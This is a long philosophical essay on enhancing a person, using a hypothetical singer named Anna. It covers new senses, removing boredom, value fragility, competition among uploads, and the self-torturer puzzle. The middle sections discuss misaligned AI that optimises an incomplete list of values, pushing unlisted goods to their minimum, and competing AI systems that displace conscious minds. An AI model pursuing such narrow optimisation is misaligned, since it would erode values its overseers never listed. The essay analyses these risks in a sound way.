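A new sense competes for attention. The blind pianist Maria Theresia von Paradis, whom Mesmer treated in 1777, reportedly told her father that she had been happier blind. He said she now struggled to play pieces she had once played perfectly, because she watched her fingers. Other doctors doubted that she could see at all, so the story may not be true, but something similar happened to May. When he first skied with his eyes open, the slopes rushing towards him alarmed him so much that he often shut his eyes. If Anna felt a tug to the north throughout the *St Matthew Passion*, she might sing it worse.

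New abilities also create wants that can be frustrated. S.B. wouldn't have longed to drive if he had stayed blind. The north belt seems to have created such a want in Wächter. Sunny Bains reported in *Wired* in 2007 that Wächter felt lost when the study ended, sometimes felt a phantom buzzing, and bought a satellite navigation device that he kept checking.

The philosopher Christoph Fehige has argued that creating a want does a person no good even when she gets what she wants. In his example, we paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. Her wish comes true, but we don't seem to have done her a favour. If Fehige is right, a new want can at best leave Anna as well off as before, and it makes her worse off whenever it goes unmet. I think he is right about Kate's wish but not about all new wants. Anna's love of music started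 as a new want when she was nine, and it has done more for her than spare her frustration. A hedonist would say this is because music gives her pleasure. Others would say it is because music is worth caring about in a way that the colour of a distant tree is not.

Finally, an addition can lower the worth of older pleasures. Once he could see, S.B. could still mend things as well as before, but he had taken pride in doing it blind. Older pleasures may also seem weaker by contrast with new ones. In 1978 Philip Brickman and his colleagues compared 22 lottery winners with 22 of their neighbours and found that the winners got less pleasure from ordinary things such as talking with a friend or eating breakfast. The study was small, and larger ones have since found that winning makes people more satisfied with their lives. So older pleasures needn't fade, and when they do, the new ones may more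 than make up for the loss.

The total can still go down. Suppose that singing is worth 10 a week to Anna and the magnetic sense would be worth 4. If neither affected the other, she would have 14 with the treatment. But if the new sense distracts her, so that singing is worth only 7, and her unmet wish to travel to places with interesting magnetic fields subtracts 2, she ends up with 7 + 4 − 2, or 9. She is worse off than before, even though the new sense is good and the clinic has removed nothing.

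### When is an addition a Pareto improvement?

An off switch would stop a new sense from competing for attention, but it might not prevent other harms. If Anna could silence the sense whenever she liked, she could sing undisturbed and consult it only when she was lost. S.B. had something like an off switch, since he could shut his eyes, and he often went without light. He still didn't regain his pride, because he now knew what other people saw, and they expected him to use his sight. H.D. and Virgil felt better only after they had gone back to living as blind people.

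So a switch is not enough. To be no worse by any of the standards consulted, an addition must also leave Anna's other abilities and attachments intact and as valuable to her as before. It must not lead other people to expect more of her than she can do. If it gives her new wants, she must be able to satisfy them without giving up things she already cares about. It then needs only to be better by one standard, which is easy for a sense that is useful or pleasant, or that lets her learn something about the world.

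New information through an old sense has the best chance of passing. A discreet signal could help Anna find her way home, which she already wants to do, so even Fehige could count it as a gain. A new quality of experience might pass if she can enjoy it without needing it, as she can with olo. A new source of value is very unlikely to pass, because on Fehige's view a single disappointment would make it a loss. By that standard, falling in love for the first time and Anna's first choir practice would also fail.

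Few people would refuse either on those grounds. If, as Bostrom suggests, there are ways of living better than any human has known, people would probably have to start caring about new things to appreciate them, and accept the risk of new disappointments. Anna can therefore accept a Pareto improvement with little further thought, but she shouldn't reject an addition just because it isn't one. Before deciding on the magnetic sense, she can at least wear the belt for seven weeks and see whether she still enjoys choir practice.

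## Is there a trait whose loss would make the rest worthless?

Anna's choir often spends half a rehearsal on the same eight bars. Suppose the clinic offers to remove her boredom, so that the fortieth repetition would please her as much as the first. Yudkowsky listed three traits, boredom, sympathy and consciousness, and claimed that losing any one of them would destroy most of the value of the future. He admitted that drawing up such a list was a fool's errand, because human nature is so complicated. He also thought that humans might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three.

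### One missing value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something steers it by values inherited in detail from human ones. He wasn't asking for a future full of humans. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, but he thought it would come about only if somebody's values favoured it. He described three minds that each lack a single human value:

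- A mind that doesn't mind repetition finds the best experience available and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that wants the feelings humans enjoy, but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either.
- A mind that places no value on experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this one was possible.)

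He didn't think every omission would be so costly, only that more than one would be.

Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind would find replaying one experience forever pointless only if it valued variety, which this mind doesn't. It might know that humans would object. Anna would be in the same position after taking the counting pill.

People often confuse two claims. The first is that a mind without one of these traits is worth little. The second is that if something very powerful reshapes the world according to a list of values with one item missing, the resulting world is worth little. Yudkowsky's examples support the second claim, because each of his minds controls everything within reach, whereas Anna without boredom would control little more than her flat.

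### What would replace boredom?

Yudkowsky uses "boredom" to mean more than an unpleasant feeling. He says an activity becomes boring when it has nothing left to teach. He makes exceptions for simple processes that nobody could avoid repeating, such as breathing, and for very general ones, such as thinking, which leave room for endless variety. Between these extremes, people want steady novelty, which changing the colour of the pixels in a video game doesn't provide.

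It is harder to say how much novelty people should want. Aliens who were less easily bored than humans might play the best level of the best game forever. Aliens who were more easily bored might look at one day of one human life and see no reason to look at any others. Humans would think these aliens too restless to get good at anything. Because a person's tendency to get bored could be raised or lowered, Anna could apply the reversal test to her own level. Some of Yudkowsky's readers suspected he was describing his own tastes, since many people happily play the same racing game thousands of times.

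An obvious reply to Yudkowsky is that almost any agent needs to explore, so something like boredom would come back because it is useful. Suppose a mind gets 10 units of whatever it wants each day from the best activity it knows. If it spends a day on something new, it has a 1 in 20 chance of finding an activity worth 12 a day, which it can then repeat, and otherwise it gets nothing that day. With 200 days left, trying something new is worth 0.05 × (12 + 199 × 2), or 20.5, on average, which is more than the 10 it gives up. With 50 days left, it is worth only 5.5. The mind should explore while more than 95 days remain and then repeat the best activity it has found.

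A mind with a much longer future would keep searching for longer, but it would still stop once the chance of finding anything better became small enough. Yudkowsky made this point without the numbers. He thought natural selection gave humans a taste for novelty because exploring was useful, and that humans now want novelty for its own sake. An agent that explores only as a means has no reason to continue once exploring is no longer useful.

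One reader answered that this describes a mind without competitors, and that in a changing world full of rivals, a mind that stopped learning would lose. As evidence, he pointed out that parrots and dogs suffer when they have nothing to do, while spiders and sea urchins apparently don't. The animals that get bored tend to have large brains, long lives and varied surroundings, so they benefit from learning. The comparison is loose, because he judged which animals tolerate boredom mainly by how little they move. The argument also favors keeping boredom only as long as rivals continue to change the world.

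### Could the feeling go and the motive stay?

In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), David Pearce argued that biotechnology should eventually abolish suffering in all sentient life. He proposed gradients of well-being, in which the worst moments would be better than today's best, but some moments would still be better than others. He wanted to keep these differences because people who were always equally blissful would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

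Suppose Anna's experiences now range from −10 to 10. If the clinic added 25 to all of them, they would range from 15 to 35. A dull evening would feel wonderful, but a good concert would feel better still, so she would have the same reason to go out. Boredom would no longer be unpleasant, but it would still direct her towards something new.

Pearce's proposal works only if people respond to differences between experiences and not to how bad the worst ones are. Jo Cameron, who feels almost no pain or anxiety, is happy, which supports the proposal, but her unnoticed injuries suggest that a mild signal would not always protect people as well as pain does. Boredom is a better candidate than pain for replacement with a milder signal because it doesn't require an immediate response.

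Pearce and Yudkowsky have a more basic disagreement about whether variety is valuable for its own sake. Yudkowsky thinks it is. If only the quality of experience counts, as Pearce holds, the millionth replay of a perfect experience is as good as the first, and variety matters only as a means to better experiences. No discovery about minds would force either of them to change his view. Bernard Williams's example of a bored immortal doesn't settle the question either, because her problem was that she could still feel bored.

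### A person without one of the three

Clive Wearing, an English musician and choral conductor, lost almost all his ability to form new memories after a brain infection in 1985. He would greet his wife with delight when she came into the room, even if she had left only minutes earlier. He still disliked repetition but couldn't remember enough to notice it, and his condition often distressed him. But his hundredth greeting still had worth, even though ninety-nine others had come before it. Anna's fortieth run through the eight bars would have worth too, and she would still have her friends, her niece and her other reasons for doing things. She might waste years on something she had finished learning from, which would be a real loss, but her life would still be worth a great deal.

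A world may need sympathy even though a single life without it can be worth living. People with psychopathy feel little when others suffer, yet a psychopath's toothache still matters and so does his enjoyment of a concert. His lack of sympathy mostly harms other people, and his other good qualities may make him more dangerous, as courage can in someone who enjoys cruelty. A choir of sixty can usually cope with one such member, because the others look after each other and watch him, but a choir made up entirely of such people would have to rely on rules and self-interest.

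Of the three traits, consciousness is the only one whose loss would plausibly make the rest worthless. A person who lacks boredom or sympathy can still have experiences worth having. But suppose the clinic could replace Anna with something that sang, joked and remembered birthdays exactly as she does, but felt nothing. A hedonist would say that nothing could be good or bad for it. Theories that value friendship and knowledge lead to nearly the same conclusion, because it is hard to see what these would be worth to something with no point of view. Her niece might benefit from having it around, but only as she benefits from a good book. Some philosophers disagree because they doubt that consciousness is the kind of thing people take it to be.

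### A world made from an incomplete list

The claim about worlds has a mathematical version. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who cares about several features of the world and has a powerful machine to change it for her. She can tell the machine about only some of those features. Their model assumes that:

- she always prefers more of any feature, if the others stay the same;
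- resources are limited, so past some point more of one feature means less of another;
- each feature has a minimum;
- the machine raises its score on the listed features as far as it can and gives no weight to the rest.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" considers a machine that maximizes a list of features that leaves out some of what people value. It proves that if the world settles into a final state, every unlisted feature ends up at its minimum. Suppose variety isn't on the list and some of it remains. The machine could then reduce variety slightly and use the freed resources to raise something on the list, so the world hasn't reached its final state.

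This doesn't have to be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions under which it isn't. First, for any level of value *u*, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least *u* must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, a big enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad. Second, at least one unlisted feature must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the machine will eventually push the world's value down to any level, however low, whatever incomplete list it is given. If the compactness condition fails, some incomplete lists can avoid this.

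In their example, a website's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they give the machine only two of these as goals. The total value rises at first, while both goals are easy to improve. It then levels off and falls below where it began, whichever two they choose.

How much value is lost when one item is missing depends on how the items combine. Suppose a world divides 100 units of resources equally among twenty goods, and each good contributes the square root of what it receives, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Each good gets 5 units, and the total value is 20 × √5, or about 44.7. If one good is left out, the other nineteen share the 100 units and the total is about 43.6, which is 97.5 per cent of the original value. If we multiply the contributions instead of adding them,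 leaving out one good reduces the total to zero, because that good contributes zero.

The total value stays positive because the missing good can't contribute less than zero. This may well be true of variety. If the list left out freedom from suffering, the worst possible total would be much lower, since a world can contain a vast amount of pain.

The theorem has no bearing on what a being is worth. It assumes a machine that takes resources from everything left off its list and meets no resistance. A woman who doesn't get bored doesn't take variety out of other people's lives. The theorem would apply to her only if she controlled the world and wanted to maximise something.

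Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid the bad outcome. If the machine can leave every unlisted feature unchanged, any improvement in the listed features is a real improvement. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the list so that it always includes what matters most to her at the time. This is guaranteed to help only if the machine wastes nothing and works slowly enough for her to keep up. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites their paper among works on a related remedy, limiting how hard a system optimises.

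Revising the list works only if the person's own values stay the same. If the machine also changed Anna, she couldn't rely on revision, because once she lost her dislike of repetition, she would look at a repetitive world and see nothing to add to the list.

### How close is close enough?

Leaving an item out completely is an unusual kind of mistake. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, compared it to describing a face and forgetting to mention the nostrils. Modern AI systems learn from many examples instead of a written description, and the faces they generate are imperfect but usually still look like faces. She suspected that learned copies of human values would be similar. A future based on them might fall short of the best possible one and still be one that people would call wonderful.

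Critics replied that nobody knows how to measure closeness between sets of values. Two sets can be close by one measure and far apart by another, and people have the same difficulty in saying how far apart two minds are. The critics also pointed out that when researchers search for the image an object-recognition program responds to most strongly, they often find a meaningless pattern, even if the program is good at recognising ordinary photographs.

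The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains the general worry in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). Two sets of values may agree about everything people ordinarily encounter, but disagree about the far larger range of possibilities searched by something that optimises very hard. The best outcome according to slightly wrong values might then be no better, according to the right ones, than an outcome picked at random. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's comparison with train lines that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map. Most moral theories agree about theft and charity, but if we follow each far enough, one recommends filling the universe with drugged rats and another recommends singing hymns for ever. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, because it leaves open when and why the agreement breaks down.

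He then applies it to people. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of a perfect experience, or with life in an experience machine. If Yudkowsky is right that these choices destroy all value, these friends are as bad for the future as a machine that turns everything into paperclips, Yudkowsky's usual example of a worthless outcome. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of pleasure would be just as bad by each other's standards. A person's own values also shift a little when she reads a book or falls in love, so Anna would have to distrust the person she will be next year.

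Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. People might agree after enough reflection, but he notes that nobody has defended this claim. He thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining that one agent takes control of everything and optimises without limit. People have never shared a single set of values, and they get along partly because nobody has that much power. A commenter on his essay added that population growth constantly brings in people whose values differ from ours, and that most of us are no worse off for it.

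Differences of value seem much less dangerous when power is spread out. But spreading power is not enough to protect a trait, because many people competing can lose something none of them wanted to lose.

### Losing a trait that nobody chose to lose

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two ways this could happen. Both involve *uploads*, minds recreated on computers from detailed brain scans. Uploads can copy themselves almost instantly.

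In the scenario Bostrom calls the Mindless Outsourcers, uploads start by hiring a specialised program to do their arithmetic, because this costs less than keeping the ability themselves. Later, also to save money, they hire programs to put their thoughts into words and to manage their personal lives. Some prefer to do these things for themselves, as some people prefer to knit their own cardigans, but they earn less and can't afford as many copies of themselves. The result may be a rich and complicated society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom compares its members to corporations, which most people value only for what they do for human beings.

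He admits that bundles of abilities about the size of a human mind might be the most efficient. For example, a program that does mathematics might have to fit closely with one that handles language. But he sees no strong reason to expect this once minds can swap parts freely.

In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the uploads stay conscious but no longer do anything for its own sake. Humour, music, friendship and games once helped people leave descendants. But Bostrom suggests that in an economy of uploads, the most successful minds might do nothing but repetitive work, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

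Suppose one kind of upload works all the time and doubles in number every month, while another makes time for music and multiplies by only 1.8. If they start in equal numbers, the music lovers make up about half a per cent of the population after fifty months, even though no one has attacked them or persuaded them to give up music. Their number has still grown more than five trillion-fold. Bostrom distinguishes being outcompeted in this way from dying out, which happens when resources run short. He thinks even the shrinking share would be a disaster, because most of the world's resources would go to lives with little of value in them.

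People have leisure now partly because they don't reproduce as fast as they could. For two centuries the economy has grown faster than the population, so average incomes have risen. If uploads doubled every week and the economy doubled every year, average income would fall by almost half each week, and soon nobody could afford to spend time on hobbies that earn no money.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that art would survive as a way to impress others, like a peacock's tail. Many such displays serve to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would provide better evidence of its abilities than a poem. And many costly displays, such as ceremonies in which chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth, have no value in themselves.

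Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compares all this to an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman published in 1967. Spiegelman put RNA from a virus into a dish with everything it needed for copying, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. Strands that copied faster took over. By Sotala's account, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220 after 74 generations. Spiegelman's paper reported a smaller loss, of 83 per cent. The lost parts had helped the virus infect bacteria, which it no longer had to do.

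Sotala fears that technology will do the same for minds. Much of what people value about themselves may exist because of constraints, such as having separate brains or being unable to rewrite their desires. If technology removes those constraints, minds that drop the valued traits will outcompete minds that keep them.

The comparison illustrates selection without a plan well, since RNA cannot intend to become shorter. But Spiegelman supplied the copying enzyme and the raw materials, and he chose when to move the strands, so the conditions favoured fast copying over almost everything else. Uploads would have to keep their own world running, and they could see what was happening to them and try to stop it.

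### Can anyone protect the traits?

Bostrom thinks that trying to prevent the ruthless types from appearing won't work. Copying errors would be easy to avoid, but people also change as they learn, grow and combine new abilities, and a society that prevented all such change would be stagnant. And some people alive today would happily give up leisure to have more copies of themselves.

Bostrom proposes changing which kinds of minds succeed. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their inner lives and pastimes. In the example, a tax that slowed the full-time workers to a factor of 1.8 would keep the two groups equal. He doubts that a free market would achieve this unaided. The ruthless might steal from the others or bend the laws in their favour, and the others might lose their own values over time. Even if a million people all want music to survive, each can see that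 her own contribution makes almost no difference, so she spends her money on something else.

A tax in one country isn't enough, because a neighbour without it would still double every month, and selection would favour the neighbour. Bostrom concludes that if this is where competition leads, only a *singleton* could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which could be a democratic world government or even a moral code that everyone enforces.

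He also suggests a smaller-scale safeguard. Before changing herself, a person could authorise someone she trusts to reverse the change if it alters her in a way she wouldn't have approved of beforehand. Anna could give her brother this power for a year. He would judge the change by her original standard even if she no longer held it, and could reverse changes she might not notice herself.

Bostrom does not claim that either scenario is likely, and he warns that a singleton might become a permanent tyranny. That is a serious risk to accept for protection against a danger that may never arrive. Sotala expects every such effort to fail. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The past and future of good and evil*, calls the wish to coordinate against competition the "forager view" and suggests that wealth and peace have let modern people drift back towards the attitudes of small foraging bands. He may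 be right about where the wish came from, but that doesn't show that the traits aren't worth protecting. Anna's love of music, for example, is still worth keeping even though she got it from a choirmistress.

### Would competition bring them back?

Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, argued in December 2025 that this picture of competition is too bleak. Plankton compete fiercely for light and nutrients, yet they are very diverse. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, and each new species creates opportunities for more. Humans also evolved under fierce competition, yet they have friendship, play and curiosity. Millidge thinks such traits evolved because they help. Affection makes cooperation easier, curiosity drives exploration, and anger discourages cheating. He would expect a society of competing AI systems to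 develop something similar.

He says this requires the agents to have roughly equal power, be able to gain from trade, remember each other's behaviour and communicate well. They must also be unable to calculate the best time to cheat in every case, so that they need general rules such as "don't steal".

In a standard puzzle from game theory, two agents can sustain cooperation if they remember whether the other has cheated. Each gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, and an agent that cheats a cooperator gets 5. Suppose each will cooperate until the other cheats, and then cheat for ever. If the chance of another round is always *w*, an agent can expect 3/(1 − *w*) points from steady cooperation and 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*) from cheating now. Cooperating is at least as good when *w* is 0.5 or more, so even a completely selfish agent can have a reason to cooperate. Competition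 can therefore favour the behaviour that sympathy produces, even among agents that don't care about each other.

Millidge answers that real agents can't do all these calculations, so they adopt simple rules and come to value them. He acknowledges that AI systems might be different. They might read one another's minds, which would make cheating impossible and many human values unnecessary. They might also merge instead of trading, or be clever enough to do the calculations.

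One of his critics thinks human drives are largely arbitrary, because evolution could have produced a tool-using social animal whose instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Another argues that an AI system that acquires more hardware can fill it with copies of itself, which it has no need to befriend. If so, the past success of friendship among animals that can't copy themselves is weak evidence about minds that can.

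Both sides could be right about different periods. A comment on *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier* suggests that competitiveness and human values improve together at first. Once technology stops advancing, the world reaches a *Pareto frontier*, where getting more of one means giving up some of the other. Millidge's examples come from the period of joint improvement. Bostrom's scenarios describe what might happen at the frontier, where someone would give up music because doing so would give them a small advantage.

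Another critic grants that competing machines might develop reputations, alliances and even a form of play, but he doubts that their alliances would include humans, or anyone able to enjoy them. Corporations already have reputations and keep agreements, he says, but a world of only corporations would be dead. Whether competition would preserve consciousness depends on whether the most efficient minds need it, which nobody yet knows. Programs that imitated conscious beings well enough could replace them without anyone noticing.

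## Can a series of improvements end in something worthless?

In Bostrom's scenarios, minds lose music and consciousness through competition, without ever agreeing to it. Anna is better placed, because she has no rivals and can refuse any treatment. But even if she accepts only treatments that improve her, whether she ends up better than she began depends on what she checks at each visit.

### When the end can't be worse

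Call Anna before any treatment A₀, Anna after one visit A₁, and so on up to Aₙ. Suppose that:

- she consults the same standards at every visit;
- each standard can rank any two of these Annas, and its ranking is transitive;
- no visit makes her worse by any of the standards.

Then Aₙ is not worse than A₀ by any of them. By any one standard she consults, A₁ is at least as good as A₀ and A₂ is at least as good as A₁, so by transitivity A₂ is at least as good as A₀. Repeating this step for each later change shows that Aₙ is also at least as good as A₀ by that standard.

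If a standard counts even one visit as a real gain, it ranks the end above the beginning. Suppose it ranks A₅ above A₄ but ranks A₀ at least as high as Aₙ. We already know that A₄ is at least as good as A₀, and Aₙ at least as good as A₅. So A₄ is at least as good as A₅, which contradicts the assumption that A₅ ranks above A₄.

So a series of Pareto improvements can't end badly by the standards Anna consults, however long it is and however alien she becomes. The proof doesn't cover other standards. If she consults only a hedonist, every visit may pass and she may still end up counting railings, which Nussbaum would call a loss. But if a series ends badly by a standard she consulted, at least one of the three conditions must have failed somewhere.

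### When the values change along the way

Suppose Anna's life contains 10 units of friendship and no pleasure, and she makes ten visits, numbered 0 to 9. Each visit doubles the weight she gives to pleasure. Before visit *k* she holds standard *k*, which counts each unit of friendship as 1 and each unit of pleasure as 2ᵏ. Visit *k* removes 1 unit of friendship and adds 1.1/2ᵏ units of pleasure.

Every visit is an improvement by both the standard she holds before it and the one she holds afterwards. Beforehand, she values the new pleasure at 1.1 and the lost friendship at 1, so she gains 0.1. Afterwards, she values the same pleasure at 2.2 and the friendship still at 1, so she gains 1.2.

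| | Friendship | Pleasure | Value by her original standard | Value by the standard she then holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any visit | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| After 1 visit | 9 | 1.10 | 10.10 | 11.2 |
| After 2 visits | 8 | 1.65 | 9.65 | 14.6 |
| After 5 visits | 5 | 2.13 | 7.13 | 73.2 |
| After 10 visits | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2,250.6 |

By her original standard, her life has fallen in value from 10 to about 2.2, but by her final standard it has risen from 10 to more than 2,000, so she will be grateful to the clinic. The loss can be as large as we like, because the pleasure never adds up to more than 2.2 units, however many visits she makes. If she had started with 1,000 units of friendship and traded them all away, she would have kept about a fifth of one per cent of the original value.

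Anna's case fails the condition of consulting the same standards. She consults two standards at each visit, but the pair is different every time. At each stage of her life, both standards agree that the change is an improvement. Similarly, a man might take a series of promotions, each time losing a few friends and coming to care more about work.

Anna can stop the series by refusing any visit that would leave her worse off by her original standard. By that standard, the first visit takes her from 10 to 10.1, so she accepts it. The second would remove 1 unit of friendship for 0.55 units of pleasure, so she refuses it and stays at 10.1.

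Also consulting the values she held one visit earlier is not always enough to protect her. It is enough in this example, because she would refuse the second visit by those values too. But suppose her values drift more slowly, with the weight of pleasure growing by 5 per cent at each visit instead of doubling, and the dose of pleasure shrinking to match. Each visit is then a gain of about 0.05 by the values she held one visit earlier. If she starts with 100 units of friendship, she can trade them all away over a hundred visits and end at about 23 by her original values, although by those values she would have refused the third visit.

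The veto has a price that came up earlier, since the same rule would let a girl of seven refuse to grow up.

### Traits that back each other up

Now suppose Anna's values stay fixed. Three things make her want to go on living, and any one would be enough: the choir, her niece, and curiosity about how the world will turn out. The clinic offers to remove each of these motives. It truthfully reports in its brochure that people who lost one of the three wanted to live as much as before and had a little more peace.

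Suppose wanting to live is worth 100 to Anna, and each removal brings her peace worth 1. Judged from her starting point, each treatment is a gain of 1, so all three together look like a gain of 3. But the third also removes her desire to live, a loss of 100. The proof still holds, because the third treatment makes her worse off. She missed this because she judged every treatment by its effect on someone with all three motives, when by the third visit she would have only one left. Similarly, a healthy donor usually manages well after giving up one kidney, but doctors wouldn't take the second on the ground that losing the first did no harm.

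Tenenbaum and Raffman give a more everyday case in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. A man wants to buy milk on his way home and will pass seven grocery shops. He doesn't have to stop at any particular one, but if he has walked past the first six, he has to stop at the seventh.

Even the first removal isn't quite free. Suppose a bad year has a one in ten chance of extinguishing any given motive, and that the three fail independently. With all three, the chance of losing the wish to live is one in a thousand. With two it is one in a hundred, and with one it is one in ten. The expected value of her wish to live therefore goes from 99.9 to 99, then to 90, and finally to nothing. After adding the 1 for peace each time, the first removal gains her 0.1, the second loses her 8, and the third loses her 89. (Depression often strikes at several motives at once, so real backups probably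 protect people less than these figures imply.)

An easy remedy is for Anna to ask what each treatment would do to her as she is now, including what it would leave her depending on. This works because there is a last shop, which isn't true in other cases.

### Steps too small to notice

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man wearing an electrical device with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest ones are agonising. Once a week he may try every setting before returning to his own and deciding whether to move up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, and he can never permanently go back down. Every week the next setting looks better, since he will be richer and feel no worse. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and, as White (2017) points out, would return all of it to have the device turned off.

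Quinn thought that most people resemble this man in some way. One more bite of food gives pleasure and doesn't make a person look fatter, but many bites together do.

Some steps must have made him worse off in ways he couldn't detect, because if each setting felt exactly like the one below it, setting 1,000 would feel exactly like setting 0. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggested in 1997 that such differences might show up if the man tried the settings many times in random order and described each one. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and "moderately painful" otherwise, and call the next one "slightly painful" only 96 per cent of the time. That difference would be evidence that the second setting is more painful.

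Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, compares the case to pollution. A little pollution may be worth what the factory produces, but each further unit does as much harm as the last while the extra goods matter less and less, so past some point more pollution makes things worse overall. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) similarly treats the man's interest in avoiding pain as a matter of degree. It adds that the first few steps may be worth taking even if most are not, because extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot.

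Suppose that at setting *n* the money does him 20√*n* units of good and the pain does him *n* units of harm. His total is then 20√*n* − *n*. It rises to 100 at setting 100, falls back to 0 at setting 400, and is about −368 at setting 1,000. The first step that leaves him worse off is from 100 to 101. It adds 0.9975 units of good and 1 unit of harm, a net loss of 0.0025, which no one could notice, let alone in a single week.

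On this account the self-torturer breaks the third condition, because from setting 100 onwards every step makes him slightly worse off.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object with the case of Barry, whose chronic back pain matches the self-torturer's at his stopping point. Researchers offer Barry $100,000 for one injection that will worsen the pain by an amount he can't detect, and they will never repeat the offer. Surely he may accept. But if the step is a mistake for the self-torturer, it should also be a mistake for Barry. Budolfson raises the same difficulty with a man who starts exactly at the best setting and gets one chance to move up.

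By the figures above, if the best setting is 100, accepting one more step is a mistake of only 0.0025. That is too small for anyone's sense of what is reasonable to detect, so accepting seems all right, but it would be surprising if nine hundred such mistakes were harmless.

A harder case for Budolfson involves chance instead of smallness. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same tiny risk of cancer and gives the same pleasure. If one cigarette is worth the risk, so is every other, and the standard theory of rational choice seems to imply that the smoker should either never smoke or never stop. But many sensible people would like to smoke a few and then quit.

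Suppose each of Anna's treatments carries a 1 per cent chance of destroying her capacity for love. After a hundred treatments, the chance that she still has it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If love is worth 100 to her and each treatment brings a separate benefit worth 1.1, each treatment is a good bet on its own. So are all hundred together, with gains of 110 against an expected loss of about 63. The proof still holds, but it guarantees only that the final gamble is no worse than where she started. She will more likely than not end up unable to love anyone. If that seems unacceptable, then either love is worth much more than 100 to her, in which case she should have refused the first treatment, or she cares about the overall risk in a way that we can't see by considering any one treatment alone.

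Anna's position is also worse than the self-torturer's, because his preferences never change. At setting 1,000 he knows how badly he has done, and Quinn even lets him try every setting once a week. Anna can't return to her former self for an afternoon to compare. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe an amnesiac self-torturer who forgets each step, believes that his pain comes from an accident, and expects no further offers. He seems perfectly reasonable every time he turns the dial. A treatment that dimmed Anna's memory of how much she used to love her friends would put her in the amnesiac's position.

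### When "better" doesn't add up

Another possibility is that the self-torturer's ranking isn't transitive, so every step really is an improvement even though the end is worse than the beginning.

People sometimes have such preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Jay can take a fascinating job with low pay, a fairly interesting one with decent pay, or a dull one with very high pay. He prefers the fascinating job to the fairly interesting one, and the fairly interesting one to the dull one, because in each case the difference in pay is too small to matter. But he prefers the dull job to the fascinating one, because that difference in pay is enormous.

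The usual objection to preferences like Jay's is the *money pump*. Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar each time to exchange the one he owns for one he likes better. He starts with C and $100, trades for B, then A, then C, and ends up with C again and $97. This shows that someone with circular preferences can be exploited, but the self-torturer can't be exploited this way because he can't go back to an earlier setting. MacIntosh (2010), in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination*, denies that it is irrational to have intransitive preferences or to act on them. He accepts that a self-torturer who really has such preferences should go all the way to 1,000. That is hard to believe, because if the self-torturer had to pick one setting from the whole dial, he would never pick 1,000.

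Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin went further in the 1990s and argued that the relation "better than" is itself intransitive, whatever anyone prefers. Suppose Anna faces a slight itch that will last about two million years. The clinic offers to halve the time if she accepts slightly more intense discomfort. That looks like a good exchange, and so does the next one, which halves the time again. After twenty exchanges the ordeal lasts only about two years, but the itch has become torture. Temkin thinks that two years of torture is worse than a slight itch of any length. If so, Anna ends up much worse off even though each exchange was an improvement.

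He explains this by saying that the factors that matter in a comparison depend on what we are comparing. Length decides which of two pains is worse when they are nearly equal in intensity, but it hardly counts when one is torture and the other an itch. If he is right, the second condition of the proof can fail even for someone with fixed values and perfect perception. According to *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* (Andreou, 2015), Temkin once worried that intransitivity might be so widespread that people had no rational basis for most of their choices. Quinn held that "better than" is transitive, although he gave his self-torturer intransitive preferences.

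Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, replies to arguments of this form by comparing them with the puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet repeating this eventually leaves no sand. Most people conclude that the word "heap" is vague, and that "taking away one grain never makes a difference" can't be true at every step, although nobody can say where it fails. Similarly, some of the twenty exchanges may not be improvements, even if we can't clearly identify which ones.

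This seems enough to preserve transitivity. At the ninth exchange, for instance, Anna would swap about 8,000 years of one pain for about 4,000 years of a slightly worse one. If pain starts to become unbearable around there, it isn't obvious that she should accept. The offer looked safe because we were thinking of the first exchange, where she swaps one itch for another.

### Options that nobody can rank

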